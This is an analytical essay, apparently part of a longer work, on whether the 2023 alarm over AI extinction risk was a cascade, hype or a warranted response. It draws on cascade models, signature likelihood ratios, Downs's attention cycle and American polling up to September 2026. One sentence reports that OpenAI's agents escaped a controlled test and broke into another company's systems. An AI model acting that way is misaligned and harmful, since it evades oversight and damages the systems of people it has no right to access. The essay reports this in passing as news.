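An informational cascade begins when it makes sense for people to copy those who acted before them and ignore their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models this as a queue of people who decide in turn whether to adopt something, such as a new crop. The crop is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has one private clue, which is right more than half the time, and can see what everyone ahead decided but not their clues.

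The first person follows her own clue. The second can infer that clue from her decision. If his clue agrees with hers, he does the same, and if it conflicts, he has no reason to prefer either, so he tosses a coin. Suppose both adopt. The third person then has two decisions in favour, which outweigh a single unfavourable clue of her own, so she adopts whatever her clue is. The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from her decision. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. A million people may adopt the crop because of two clues, or one clue and a coin toss.

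Nobody in this queue is being foolish, but the result is often wrong. If each clue is right with probability *p*, a long queue settles on the correct choice with probability

*p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

If each person's clue is right 70 percent of the time, a queue of a thousand people settles on the right choice about 75 percent of the time, only slightly more often than one person deciding alone. If they pooled their clues, they would almost never be wrong.

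These cascades are also fragile. People who join later add no information, so one public clue slightly weaker than a single private one can make people consult their own clues again. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example from a New Mexico village, where a hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent in 1949, after the villagers decided it tasted worse.

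The model assumes that people see others' decisions but not the reasons for them. When they can also see the evidence, enough contrary evidence changes their minds. The extinction statement was a single sentence with a list of names, so it showed readers little more than the signatories' decisions to sign. But several signatories also explained their reasons in essays and interviews, and readers could judge those arguments for themselves.

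### Reputation and campaigns

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, added psychology and social pressure. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Talking about a danger makes it seem more plausible, which leads people to talk about it more. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade.

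An availability cascade combines two motives. Some people accept a belief because they assume that others know more. Others want to protect their reputations, so they endorse the view that seems dominant, or at least don't reject it, whatever they privately think. Either process can stay within one group, such as a circle of activists. Campaigners who understand this and try to start a cascade are "availability entrepreneurs", similar to the moral entrepreneurs in the panic reading. Their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both.

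Kuran and Sunstein focus mainly on scares that they think led to costly mistakes, such as those over chemical waste under the Love Canal neighbourhood in New York state and over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. But they say such campaigns often do good by overcoming public apathy, and they count the struggle for black civil rights as an availability cascade.

Marc Andreessen takes a darker view of the theory. In *Availability Cascades*, he calls it the most important idea he has met in 20 years and introduces it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep people alarmed with hobgoblins, "most of them imaginary". Kuran and Sunstein also apply the idea to business, describing companies that publicise unusually large damages awards to win support for changing the law. By the same standard, Andreessen's essay on past technology scares was an attempt to start a cascade of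 reassurance.

Concern for their reputations may also have kept people quiet about AI risk before 2023, as the organisers of the extinction statement believed. Kuran used this idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many people had hidden their dislike of the regimes, and when a few protested without punishment, others joined them. The extinction statement may similarly have made it safer for experts to speak.

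Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity based on social penalties becomes harder to reverse as more people join, whereas conformity based on copying stays easy to reverse. If people in 2023 were mostly copying better-informed people, a little reassuring evidence should have changed many minds. If they were protecting their reputations, the alarm should have lasted until it became respectable to doubt it.

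### What ten signatures are worth

Cascades matter for open letters because a list of names is strong evidence only if the signatories made up their own minds. Suppose each expert judges whether a danger is serious, is right 70 percent of the time, and signs a warning if they judge that it is. An expert then signs with probability 0.7 if the danger is serious and 0.3 if it is not, so one signature has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

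If ten experts judge independently and all sign, the ratios multiply to (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. If only the first two judge for themselves and the other eight follow, the ratio is (0.7/0.3)^2, or about 5.4 to 1. Bikhchandani and colleagues' coin-toss rule lowers it further, because the second expert sometimes signs against his own judgement. Once the first expert has signed, the second signs with probability 0.85 if the danger is real and 0.65 if it is not, so their two signatures together give (0.7 × 0.85)/(0.3 × 0.65), or about 3 to 1.

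The table shows how these ratios would change the estimate of a reader who initially gave the danger a 1 percent chance of being real.

| Assumption about the ten signatories | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| All judge independently, each right 70% of the time | about 4,800 | 98% |
| All judge independently, each right 55% of the time | about 7.4 | 7% |
| Two judge independently at 70%, eight follow | about 5.4 | 5% |
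| Coin-toss rule at 70%, eight follow | about 3 | 3% |
| All judge independently at 70%, but ten equally good experts refused to sign | 1 | 1% |

The second row shows that accuracy matters as much as independence. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so a figure of 70 percent is only a guess, and if experts are barely better than chance, even ten independent signatures are weak evidence. The last row concerns people who did not sign. Organisers publish the names of those who agreed, but rarely say how many they asked. Some experts may refuse because they dislike open letters or the people behind them, even if they think the danger is large, but a reader who ignores refusals will overestimate the strength of the evidence from signatures.

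### How independent were the signatories of 2023?

Nobody seems to have measured directly how independent the signatories' judgments were. The available evidence suggests that they were not just following one another, but that their judgments were far from fully independent.

Some signatories held their views long before the surge. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Stuart Russell published a book on the problem of controlling such machines in 2019. They cannot have been following the crowd of 2023, but readers who already knew their views learned nothing new from their signatures.

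Earlier views could also share a source. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a machine smarter than humans might escape control. Elon Musk recommended it that summer, and Altman praised it in his 2015 essay. Both may have checked its arguments carefully, but if Bostrom made a mistake, they may have made the same one. Their views would then not be independent, even though neither copied the other.

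Professional ties were close as well. Several founders of Anthropic had worked for Altman at OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who had once worked in Hinton's group. But these ties did not force people to agree, and LeCun became one of the best-known critics of the warnings.

The two open letters also collected names differently. The pause letter gathered most of its signatures after publication, when everyone could see the famous names at the top, so the 20,000th signature added almost no evidence of independent concern. The Center for AI Safety gathered the first few hundred names for the extinction statement before publishing the list, so those people signed without seeing it in the news, although they may have known who else had agreed.

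The signatories' reasons are the hardest part to assess. In the interviews, early signatories of the pause letter gave varied motives, often unrelated to extinction. This variety suggests that people were thinking for themselves, but it also means that many of them were not endorsing the claim that readers took their signatures to support. If a list of ten names contained four circles of friends, each following one well-informed member, the ratio would be (0.7/0.3)^4, or about 30 to 1. A ratio of roughly that size, well above 5.4 and far below 4,800, seems a reasonable guess for ten of the better-known signatories, if the 70 percent figure is roughly right.

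### How one story made room for the next

The press coverage of 2023 looks more like a cascade than the experts' judgements do. By early in the year, ChatGPT had made chatbots interesting enough that a newspaper devoted thousands of words to a conversation with Bing. That conversation introduced readers to a character, Sydney, and made them more receptive to bad news when GPT-4 appeared in March.

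The day after the extinction statement, an AI researcher described the next steps in The Conversation. Microsoft researchers wrote a paper claiming that GPT-4 showed "sparks of artificial general intelligence", meaning roughly human-level ability, and submitted it on the date shown on the pause letter, which cites the paper in its notes. Eliezer Yudkowsky then argued in Time that the letter did not go far enough, and a reporter asked the White House press secretary about his essay. When Hinton left Google in May, he fitted a story that editors were already running. The extinction statement followed four weeks later, and within ten days the British government had announced a summit.

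The article attributes part of this to groupthink and describes scientists as no more immune to it than anyone else. It notes that GPT-3, released in 2020, had many of ChatGPT's abilities, and that researchers wrote papers on its strengths and weaknesses while "the world carried on as always". This is good evidence that public interest in early 2023 did not closely follow technical progress. It is weaker evidence about experts, since GPT-4 was a clear advance on GPT-3, and citing a paper about GPT-4's abilities is an ordinary way to respond to evidence.

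The links also explain the publicity better than they explain the events. OpenAI would have released GPT-4 whether or not Bing had misbehaved, and Hinton, who was 75, also cited his age as a reason for retiring. But without the earlier stories, his departure might have been covered only in the technology pages.

Sociologists had described this kind of feedback decades earlier. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treated public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete in arenas such as newspapers, parliaments, courts and charitable foundations. A problem that succeeds in one arena has a better chance elsewhere because people in each arena watch the others, as when officials read newspaper reports about what other officials are doing. Each arena also has a limited "carrying capacity", since front-page space and parliamentary time are finite,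 and a problem needs fresh drama to keep its place.

This competition sorts problems into three tiers, according to Frank Geels and Caetano Penna, who are quoted in *Celebrity status*, a post on Marc Hudson's website. A few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep raising them, and most stay on the margins. The risk of extinction from AI rose from the margins or the middle tier to the top in a few months of 2023. On Hilgartner and Bosk's account, it could then lose its place to a more dramatic war or election, even if the danger had not changed.

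### Downs's cycle

The best-known account of the fall in attention comes from the economist Anthony Downs, who wondered how long Americans would stay interested in pollution. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), he described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle".

In the pre-problem stage, some experts or interest groups are alarmed by a bad situation, but the public is not. Downs thought that conditions were usually worse at this point than when the public noticed. The second stage, alarmed discovery, often follows dramatic events. People are frightened but confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly, partly because voters expect politicians to say so. In the third stage, they learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and that many people benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem, as drivers benefit from the cars that produce smog.

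Interest then declines. Some people become discouraged, some avoid thinking about the subject because they find it threatening, and others are bored. Meanwhile another issue is usually reaching its own stage of alarmed discovery. In the final, post-problem stage, the original issue receives less attention, with occasional revivals. But the agencies and programmes that governments created at the height of interest usually survive, so the issue gets more attention on average than it did before the cycle began.

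The early stages fit 2023 fairly well. Specialists had worried about AI for years, and ChatGPT, the Bing conversation and GPT-4 were the dramatic events. The pause letter had some of the second stage's optimism, since it proposed that experts write adequate safety protocols in about six months, but Yudkowsky did not share that optimism. The costs were plain by the time of the fight over California's SB 1047. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, is the kind of body that remains after the excitement that led to it has faded.

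Downs thought the problems that go through the cycle usually share three features. Most people don't suffer from them directly, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from their causes, and they are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. The first two apply to the risk of extinction from AI, because nobody has suffered from it yet and many people use AI products. It is less clear whether the third does. Extinction is an exciting subject, but television crews have nothing to film, and people soon get used to a chatbot's odd behaviour. Downs expected interest in pollution to last longer than interest in most other problems, partly because pollution threatened nearly everyone.

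Thingfinder's blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), which reprints Downs's account, notes a similar pattern in Gallup's polls about the most important problem facing the United States, where economic worries persist while most other issues come and go. Downs's cycle is still as hard to test as Grady and Castro's, because its stages have no fixed length and interest can revive during the last one. Gupta (2015), in *Anthony Downs, "Up and Down with Ecology"*, also separates holding an opinion on an issue from paying attention to it, so concern about AI could outlast the headlines.

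Downs thought that attention faded while problems remained "largely unresolved". A loss of interest in extinction from AI would therefore be very weak evidence that the danger had been imaginary, as Orben's account of how panics end also implies.

### Does fear follow the headlines?

If attention feeds on itself, the amount of coverage should frighten people even when its content does not. The sociologist Allan Mazur proposed this in the 1980s after studying disputes over nuclear power and water fluoridation. He thought heavy coverage of a technical controversy increased opposition even when the articles were balanced, because many readers take the dispute itself as a sign of danger.

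*Worlds apart* (Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues, 1999) compared surveys from Europe and the United States in 1996 and 1997 with press coverage and policy since 1984, to explain why Europeans were more troubled by genetically modified food. O'Sullivan reported in *Americans are 'more positive' about GM foods than Europeans* that European newspapers had carried more stories on food biotechnology than the Washington Post. Their coverage was generally more positive, even while public aversion was growing. Europeans seemed to be reacting to the number of headlines about a controversial subject, whatever the tone of the articles.

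This is suggestive, but the two continents differ in many ways. In March 1996 British ministers announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of official reassurance, so Europeans had a separate reason to distrust anyone who told them their food was safe. The next survey also complicates the idea that people simply react to the volume of coverage. In *Biotechnology and the European public*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues found widespread opposition to modified food in much of Europe in late 1999, but continued support for medical uses of the same technology. People frightened by headlines alone might have turned against both, unless the headlines were almost entirely about food. The British Parliament's science office, POST, published research on the heavy British coverage of modified food in 1999. The researchers concluded that the apparent trigger was not the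 only influence on the debate, or necessarily the main one.

The closest equivalent for AI is a set of three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025, in which more than 10,000 people in total read headlines about different kinds of AI risk. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, without making them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation. Press coverage can therefore move opinion, at least for as long as a short survey lasts. But the experiments tested the content of headlines, so they do not show whether a large number of neutral articles would do the same, which was the question in the European comparison.

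Nobody seems to have repeated that comparison for 2023. In Europe, coverage was mostly favourable while fear was growing, so researchers could separate the amount of coverage from its tone. That would be difficult for 2023, because the number of AI articles, the share that mentioned danger and the ability of the systems all rose at once. Comparing countries would work better. People in dozens of countries could use the same chatbots that spring, but the space newspapers gave to extinction varied between countries. If fear grew most where coverage was heaviest, that would support the bubble reading. If it grew most where people used the chatbots most, they were more likely to be responding to what they saw the chatbots do.

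### Telling a cascade from a common response

Many experts changed their minds in the same spring, but this alone does not show whether they were copying each other or responding to the same evidence, just as people may open their umbrellas at once because they are copying each other or because it has started to rain. The timing of each expert's change, their private opinions and their reactions to dissent are more informative.

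Under the cascade account, people should change their minds after prominent people have publicly done so, and the less informed should follow the better informed. If people were responding to evidence, they should change their minds as new systems are released, and those with early access should do so first. OpenAI hired more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release, so they are a good group to ask. Any of them who became alarmed in the autumn of 2022 did so before alarm was widespread.

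Public statements are a poor guide to when people changed their minds. Hinton did not sign the pause letter in March and spoke out in May, but that doesn't necessarily mean he was following others. He told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left his job. To use the timing as evidence, researchers would need private emails, diaries or drafts.

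Private opinions also help to distinguish the two kinds of cascade, because copying better-informed people changes what someone believes, while protecting a reputation changes only what they say. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers anonymously in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and again in the autumn of 2023. Both times, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. Fewer than one in five of the invited researchers replied, and the two groups were not identical, so the surveys could have missed small changes. Still, a strong cascade of belief within the profession, or a large response to new evidence about extinction, should have raised that figure. The result fits better with the view that many researchers already had moderate worries and began to say so in public.

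A recantation would be the best test of whether signatories had judged independently or followed one another. Suppose that one of ten independent signatories announces that the danger is not real. The odds in the earlier example would fall from about 4,800 to 1 to about 880 to 1, so the other nine would have little reason to change their minds. If only two had judged for themselves and eight had followed, a reversal by one of the two would leave one judgement on each side. The odds would fall from 5.4 to 1 to even, and the eight followers would have no reason left to hold their view. Grey goo had little other expert support when Eric Drexler backed away from it. Hinton and Bengio kept repeating their warnings after 2023, so nobody has been able to run this test on AI.

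Open dissent is the nearest substitute. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, one well-informed person who decides against the crowd can break a cascade. LeCun and Andrew Ng were as well informed as most of the signatories, and their objections were widely reported, but the alarm continued through the Bletchley summit. This counts against a single, simple cascade, but there could still have been several smaller ones, in which people followed the expert they trusted, such as Hinton or LeCun.

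## Whether attention and concern faded between 2023 and 2026

If the alarm about AI in 2023 was a bubble, hype or a moral panic, it should have fallen afterwards. Bubbles burst, hype ends in disappointment, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda's last criterion for a moral panic is that it subsides. Warranted updating implies a fall only if the news became reassuring. Americans' worry about extinction did decline in 2024, and several governments became less interested in the subject the following year. But a more general unease about AI hardly changed, and in September 2026 talk of extinction returned at least as strongly as before.

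### Gaps in the record of news and searches

Nerlich ran her newspaper search on 8 June 2023, nine days after the extinction statement, so her results cover the rise in attention but not what followed. She found that for most of the 16 years before the surge, British articles on AI and existential risk kept returning to the same few people, among them the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and, from 2015, Elon Musk.

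Researchers have since collected far more articles. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, gathered 31,252 articles that 115 news sites in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out the articles that described effects of AI and sort the harms into categories. Socioeconomic and environmental harms came up most often. Because they pooled almost three years of news, their results do not show whether coverage of extinction shrank. They also could not collect most articles behind paywalls.

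In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) drew on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024. They cite a study of the volume and tone of AI news by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, who proposed four competing narratives: existential risk, immediate harm to society, a balanced view of the risks, and "effective accelerationism", whose supporters want AI to advance as fast as possible.

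These studies describe what people argued about, but testing the bubble reading would require a monthly count of articles about extinction, made the same way from 2022 to 2026. No researcher appears to have published one. The claim that newspapers dropped the subject rests mostly on observers' impressions, such as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's 2026 essay on why people had stopped talking about an AI apocalypse. The observers are probably right, since few stories stay on front pages for two years, but nobody can say how far coverage fell.

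Search data seem to offer a more direct measure of what the public cared about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. If this is right, the public never became very worried about extinction in 2023, so there was little concern to fade.

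The way search indices work makes that conclusion less secure. Google Trends, the usual source for such charts, uses a sample to estimate a term's share of all searches in a given place and period. It then sets the highest point on the chart to 100 and scales and rounds the other values to match. Suppose that weekly searches for "AI extinction" rose from 100 to 2,000 in the middle of 2023. On its own chart, the term would rise from 5 to 100. If the same chart included a term that peaked at 400,000 searches a week, the 2,000 would come to half a point, and the twentyfold rise would look like a flat line. So if Trippenbach and colleagues plotted "AI extinction" on the same scale as the suicide stories, which attracted far more interest, the chart could have hidden a real increase.

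A search index also depends on the phrase chosen. Someone frightened about AI in May 2023 might have searched for "will AI kill us" or "Geoffrey Hinton", and neither would count as a search for "AI extinction". The index can show when interest in one phrase peaked, but it is a poor guide to how many people were interested in the subject.

Trippenbach and colleagues, campaigners who accept that AI could cause extinction, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. They had little reason to want the extinction message to fail, though the result does support their recommendation that their movement talk about jobs and children instead.

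### Polls that repeat a question

Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare because most pollsters ask a question only once. One of the best series comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned.

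In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, 38 percent of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited about AI. The share had been 37 percent in November 2021, when Pew used a slightly longer question, so the launch seems to have changed little at first. By the start of August 2023 it had risen to 52 percent. It was 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in late June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 people with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The differences since 2023 are too small to distinguish from chance.

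Most of the newly concerned had previously had mixed feelings. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share who felt equally excited and concerned fell from 46 to 36 percent, and the share who were mainly excited fell from 15 to 10 percent. Concern jumped within eight months and then stayed there for three years, which is hard to explain as a fad. But Pew asked about AI in daily life, and people can be concerned about their jobs without thinking about extinction.

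On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The pollsters worried that mentioning the letter first had primed people, so they ran a second version that also let respondents say extinction was impossible. Again, 46 percent were concerned, and 10 percent chose "impossible". By 20 November 2023, just after the Bletchley summit, YouGov found 43 percent concerned. The figure was down to 36 percent in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 people reported by MarketingProfs.

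A fall of ten points in 20 months is well beyond sampling error. It is the clearest evidence that alarm about extinction declined, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that the public was tracking the evidence, because AI systems were becoming much more capable during those months. The lack of a disaster may have reassured some people. But YouGov later reported that the share had risen since March 2025. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put the share at 61 percent among liberals, up from 42 percent in 2023, and at 44 percent among conservatives, almost unchanged from 45.

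Concern also dipped and recovered on a broader question. According to Gallup (2026), 40 percent of Americans thought in 2023 that AI did more harm than good. That share fell to 31 percent in 2025 and rose to 39 percent in 2026.

| Question put to Americans | 2023 | 2024 or 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 51%, then 50% | 52% in June |
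| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in April, 43% in November | 36% in late 2024 | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in September |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% in 2025 | 39% |

Polls with different wording cannot fill the gaps in such series. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports an August 2023 YouGov survey in which 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten humanity's existence. Three months later, a different YouGov survey found 43 percent concerned about AI ending the human race. People can believe a threat is possible without being worried about it, so comparing the two figures could wrongly suggest that alarm collapsed.

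### Did people get used to AI?

Grady and Castro expected fear to fade as people became familiar with AI, but it has not faded in Pew's surveys. Chatbot use grew enormously after August 2023, while the share of Americans who were concerned stayed within two points of 52 percent. Young adults, who use chatbots more than older adults, became more worried over the period. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports from Pew's data that the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026. In YouGov's late-2024 survey, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 percent of all respondents.

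This evidence does not settle whether familiarity with AI reduces fear. People who say they know a great deal about AI may have been reading about its dangers, and the heaviest users in each age group may still be calmer than the rest. Testing this properly would require pollsters to follow the same people as they took up the tools. But if familiarity greatly reduced fear, three years of it should have lowered the national average level of concern at least somewhat.

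Much of the continuing unease is about work. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Over the same period, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent.

People can also worry about something without giving it priority. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the campaigners behind the message test work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Even at the height of the 2023 surge, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of human extinction in a YouGov poll of Americans. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a steady share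 of people, around 60 percent in several polls, were concerned about losing control of AI, but they saw no mass movement. Such broad but shallow worry might produce majorities for regulation in surveys but few votes at elections.

### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

Governments changed course more sharply than the public did. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first after Bletchley, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed two days before the Bletchley summit. France hosted the next summit in Paris that February, called it the AI Action Summit and devoted much of the programme to investment and public services. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing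 about safety". About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the statement contained too little about national security.

Within days, Britain replaced the word "safety" in its institute's name with "security", and that June the American institute dropped "safety" too, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. We would expect these changes if a bubble had burst, but elections and rivalry with China explain them at least as well. The arrival of a new president is little evidence of whether the danger had grown or shrunk.

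The organisations kept testing models under their new names, as we would expect from Anthony Downs's account of fading issues. Bengio's team published its first full report just before the Paris summit. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed before ChatGPT existed, came into force in August 2024 with duties for the makers of general-purpose models. Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed a lighter Californian law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. That summer, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against an attempt by Republicans in Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

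Companies began to mention the risks of AI just as governments were losing interest. For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to read 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in Britain, where directors have a legal duty to describe the main risks to the business. The share of reports that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 4.8 percent in 2022 to 9.8 percent in 2023, 30.4 percent in 2024 and 41.2 percent in 2025. It was 66.4 percent among the 339 reports processed so far for 2026. Most of the 2023 reports covered financial years that ended in 2022, so the big increase in 2024 came in the first full reporting cycle after ChatGPT's release.

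Most of these warnings have little content. Jaworski and Sutton counted a disclosure as substantive only if it described a specific mechanism and concrete measures against it, and just 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports met that standard. A typical weak disclosure states that AI changes quickly and may affect the business, which could appear in any company's report. Directors and their lawyers probably copy such sentences from competitors, much as people in Bikhchandani's queue copy those ahead of them. The risks are also ordinary. Competition led the list, followed by cyberattacks and technical failures, and none of the ten categories was loss of control over AI. Only seven reports in the whole collection described harm that AI had already done.

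The study is weaker evidence for any of the four readings for two reasons. First, the share of reports describing use of AI rose from 13.8 percent in 2020 to 45.2 percent in 2025, and a company that starts using a technology has good reason to mention its risks, regardless of news coverage. Second, the software overcounts. When Jaworski and Sutton checked a sample of 474 passages by hand, 82 percent of those the software had labelled as describing a risk did so. That error is far too small to account for a rise from 4.8 to 41.2 percent.

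### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after four months there. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (trying to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" when a BBC presenter asked him about it, according to Prospect.

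Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that rival company heads agreed within days of Coxon's post that development should slow down, while Trump said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail the country needed and China accused American executives of fearmongering. Specialists already knew everything Coxon had published, and he was not a leading figure among those who worry about AI. But he spoke after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems, and the newspaper's account treats his post as the trigger for a reaction to troubling news that had been accumulating.

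How this compares with 2023 depends on which of the three rises we measure. Attention was probably greater than in 2023, though nobody has measured both surges in the same way. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon's post had more than 115 million views. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. But X counts a view whenever a post appears on somebody's screen, and Reuters/Ipsos did not ask an equivalent question in 2023.

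Concern rose less than the headlines suggest. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August. With 1,277 respondents, a change of that size could easily be chance. Other pollsters found widespread fear, but without earlier results to compare:

- Public First, polling for Politico on 13–15 September, found that 17 percent of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) adds that 48 percent wanted a pause and 31 percent did not.
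- The same firm asked people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Across all six countries between 45 and 51 percent supported a pause, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), and an average of 12 percent expected near-certain destruction.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73 percent concerned about a potential threat to human survival.
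- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more about people using AI to harm others. Very few wanted development to stop altogether.

The only comparison with 2023 is YouGov's question about extinction, which YouGov's summary reports by political group. Liberals make up about a quarter of American adults. If nobody else had changed their minds, a 19-point rise among liberals would have added about five points to the national figure, taking it from the mid-forties to around 50 percent. Concern about extinction would then be somewhat higher than in 2023 and much higher than in late 2024.

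The rise also began well before September. Quinnipiac's and Gallup's figures for harm had already increased in 2026, and YouGov had recorded more worry about extinction since March 2025, when the subject was getting little attention. If attention drove concern, as the bubble reading holds, concern should not have grown while attention was low. Worry about jobs could explain much of the general unease, but it does not easily explain the growing worry about extinction.

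Company heads went further in their public statements during this surge than in 2023, but for some weeks the law did not move much further. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that called for no particular action. This time they and Musk publicly supported slowing development. Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, Trump announced an "AI Force", and Ursula von der Leyen promised the European Parliament talks with leading laboratories. But the House of Representatives was in recess until November, and by 20 September little federal action had followed.

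### "The new Covid panic"

Within days of Coxon's resignation, some supporters of faster AI development revived the panic explanation, seeing his departure as part of a coordinated plot to win global rules that would favour the largest companies. The known facts support only part of this claim. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Researchers at non-profit groups, some with funders connected to effective altruism, quickly spread his statement. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. As in 2023, an organised network can help explain the publicity, but it does not show whether the warning was right.

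In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) opposed comprehensive AI regulation. He argued that AI is a set of tools with separate uses in defence, medicine and commerce, which governments should regulate sector by sector. He also noted that both Trump and Lina Khan, a critic of large technology companies who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, thought existing laws could deal with dangerous AI. This is a reasonable argument about remedies, and it does not depend on the fear being exaggerated. Someone who thought extinction quite likely might still prefer to prosecute reckless companies under current law, and a complete sceptic might want new rules to protect privacy.

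Prospect's essay also describes a "current panic" and calls it odd that such familiar claims had such an effect, when Bostrom and Stephen Hawking had made similar ones a decade earlier. It suggests that Coxon's post may have been a final straw after growing unease about the pace of AI, and blames journalists who assume that the people who build a technology know best what it will do. Emily Bender complained that reporters treated industry insiders as the experts and put critics in a "sceptics box". That the claims were familiar is good evidence that people were not reacting to Coxon's arguments, but they could still have been reacting to the events of the summer, which were new.

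The political gap that opened in the polls is hard to explain as a response to evidence. In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about extinction, but by September 2026, after the same incidents and warnings, they were 17 points apart. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. The evidence cannot have justified both a large increase in concern and no change, unless the two groups started with very different beliefs or heard different news. Many people were probably following the politicians they trust, and Trump had dismissed the warnings. However, CBS News found that views on AI did not closely follow party, so the size of the gap seems to depend on the question.

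### Whether a panic can come back

A larger return of alarm is consistent with the panic reading. Newspapers revived the scare over the Mods and Rockers at one holiday after another, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda accept that a panic may lie dormant and reappear. The United States had a Red Scare in 1919 and 1920 and a longer one from the late 1940s. The later scare also shows that a reaction to real events can be disproportionate. The Soviet atomic test and Soviet spies in the American government helped set it off, but it ruined the careers of many people who were no threat.

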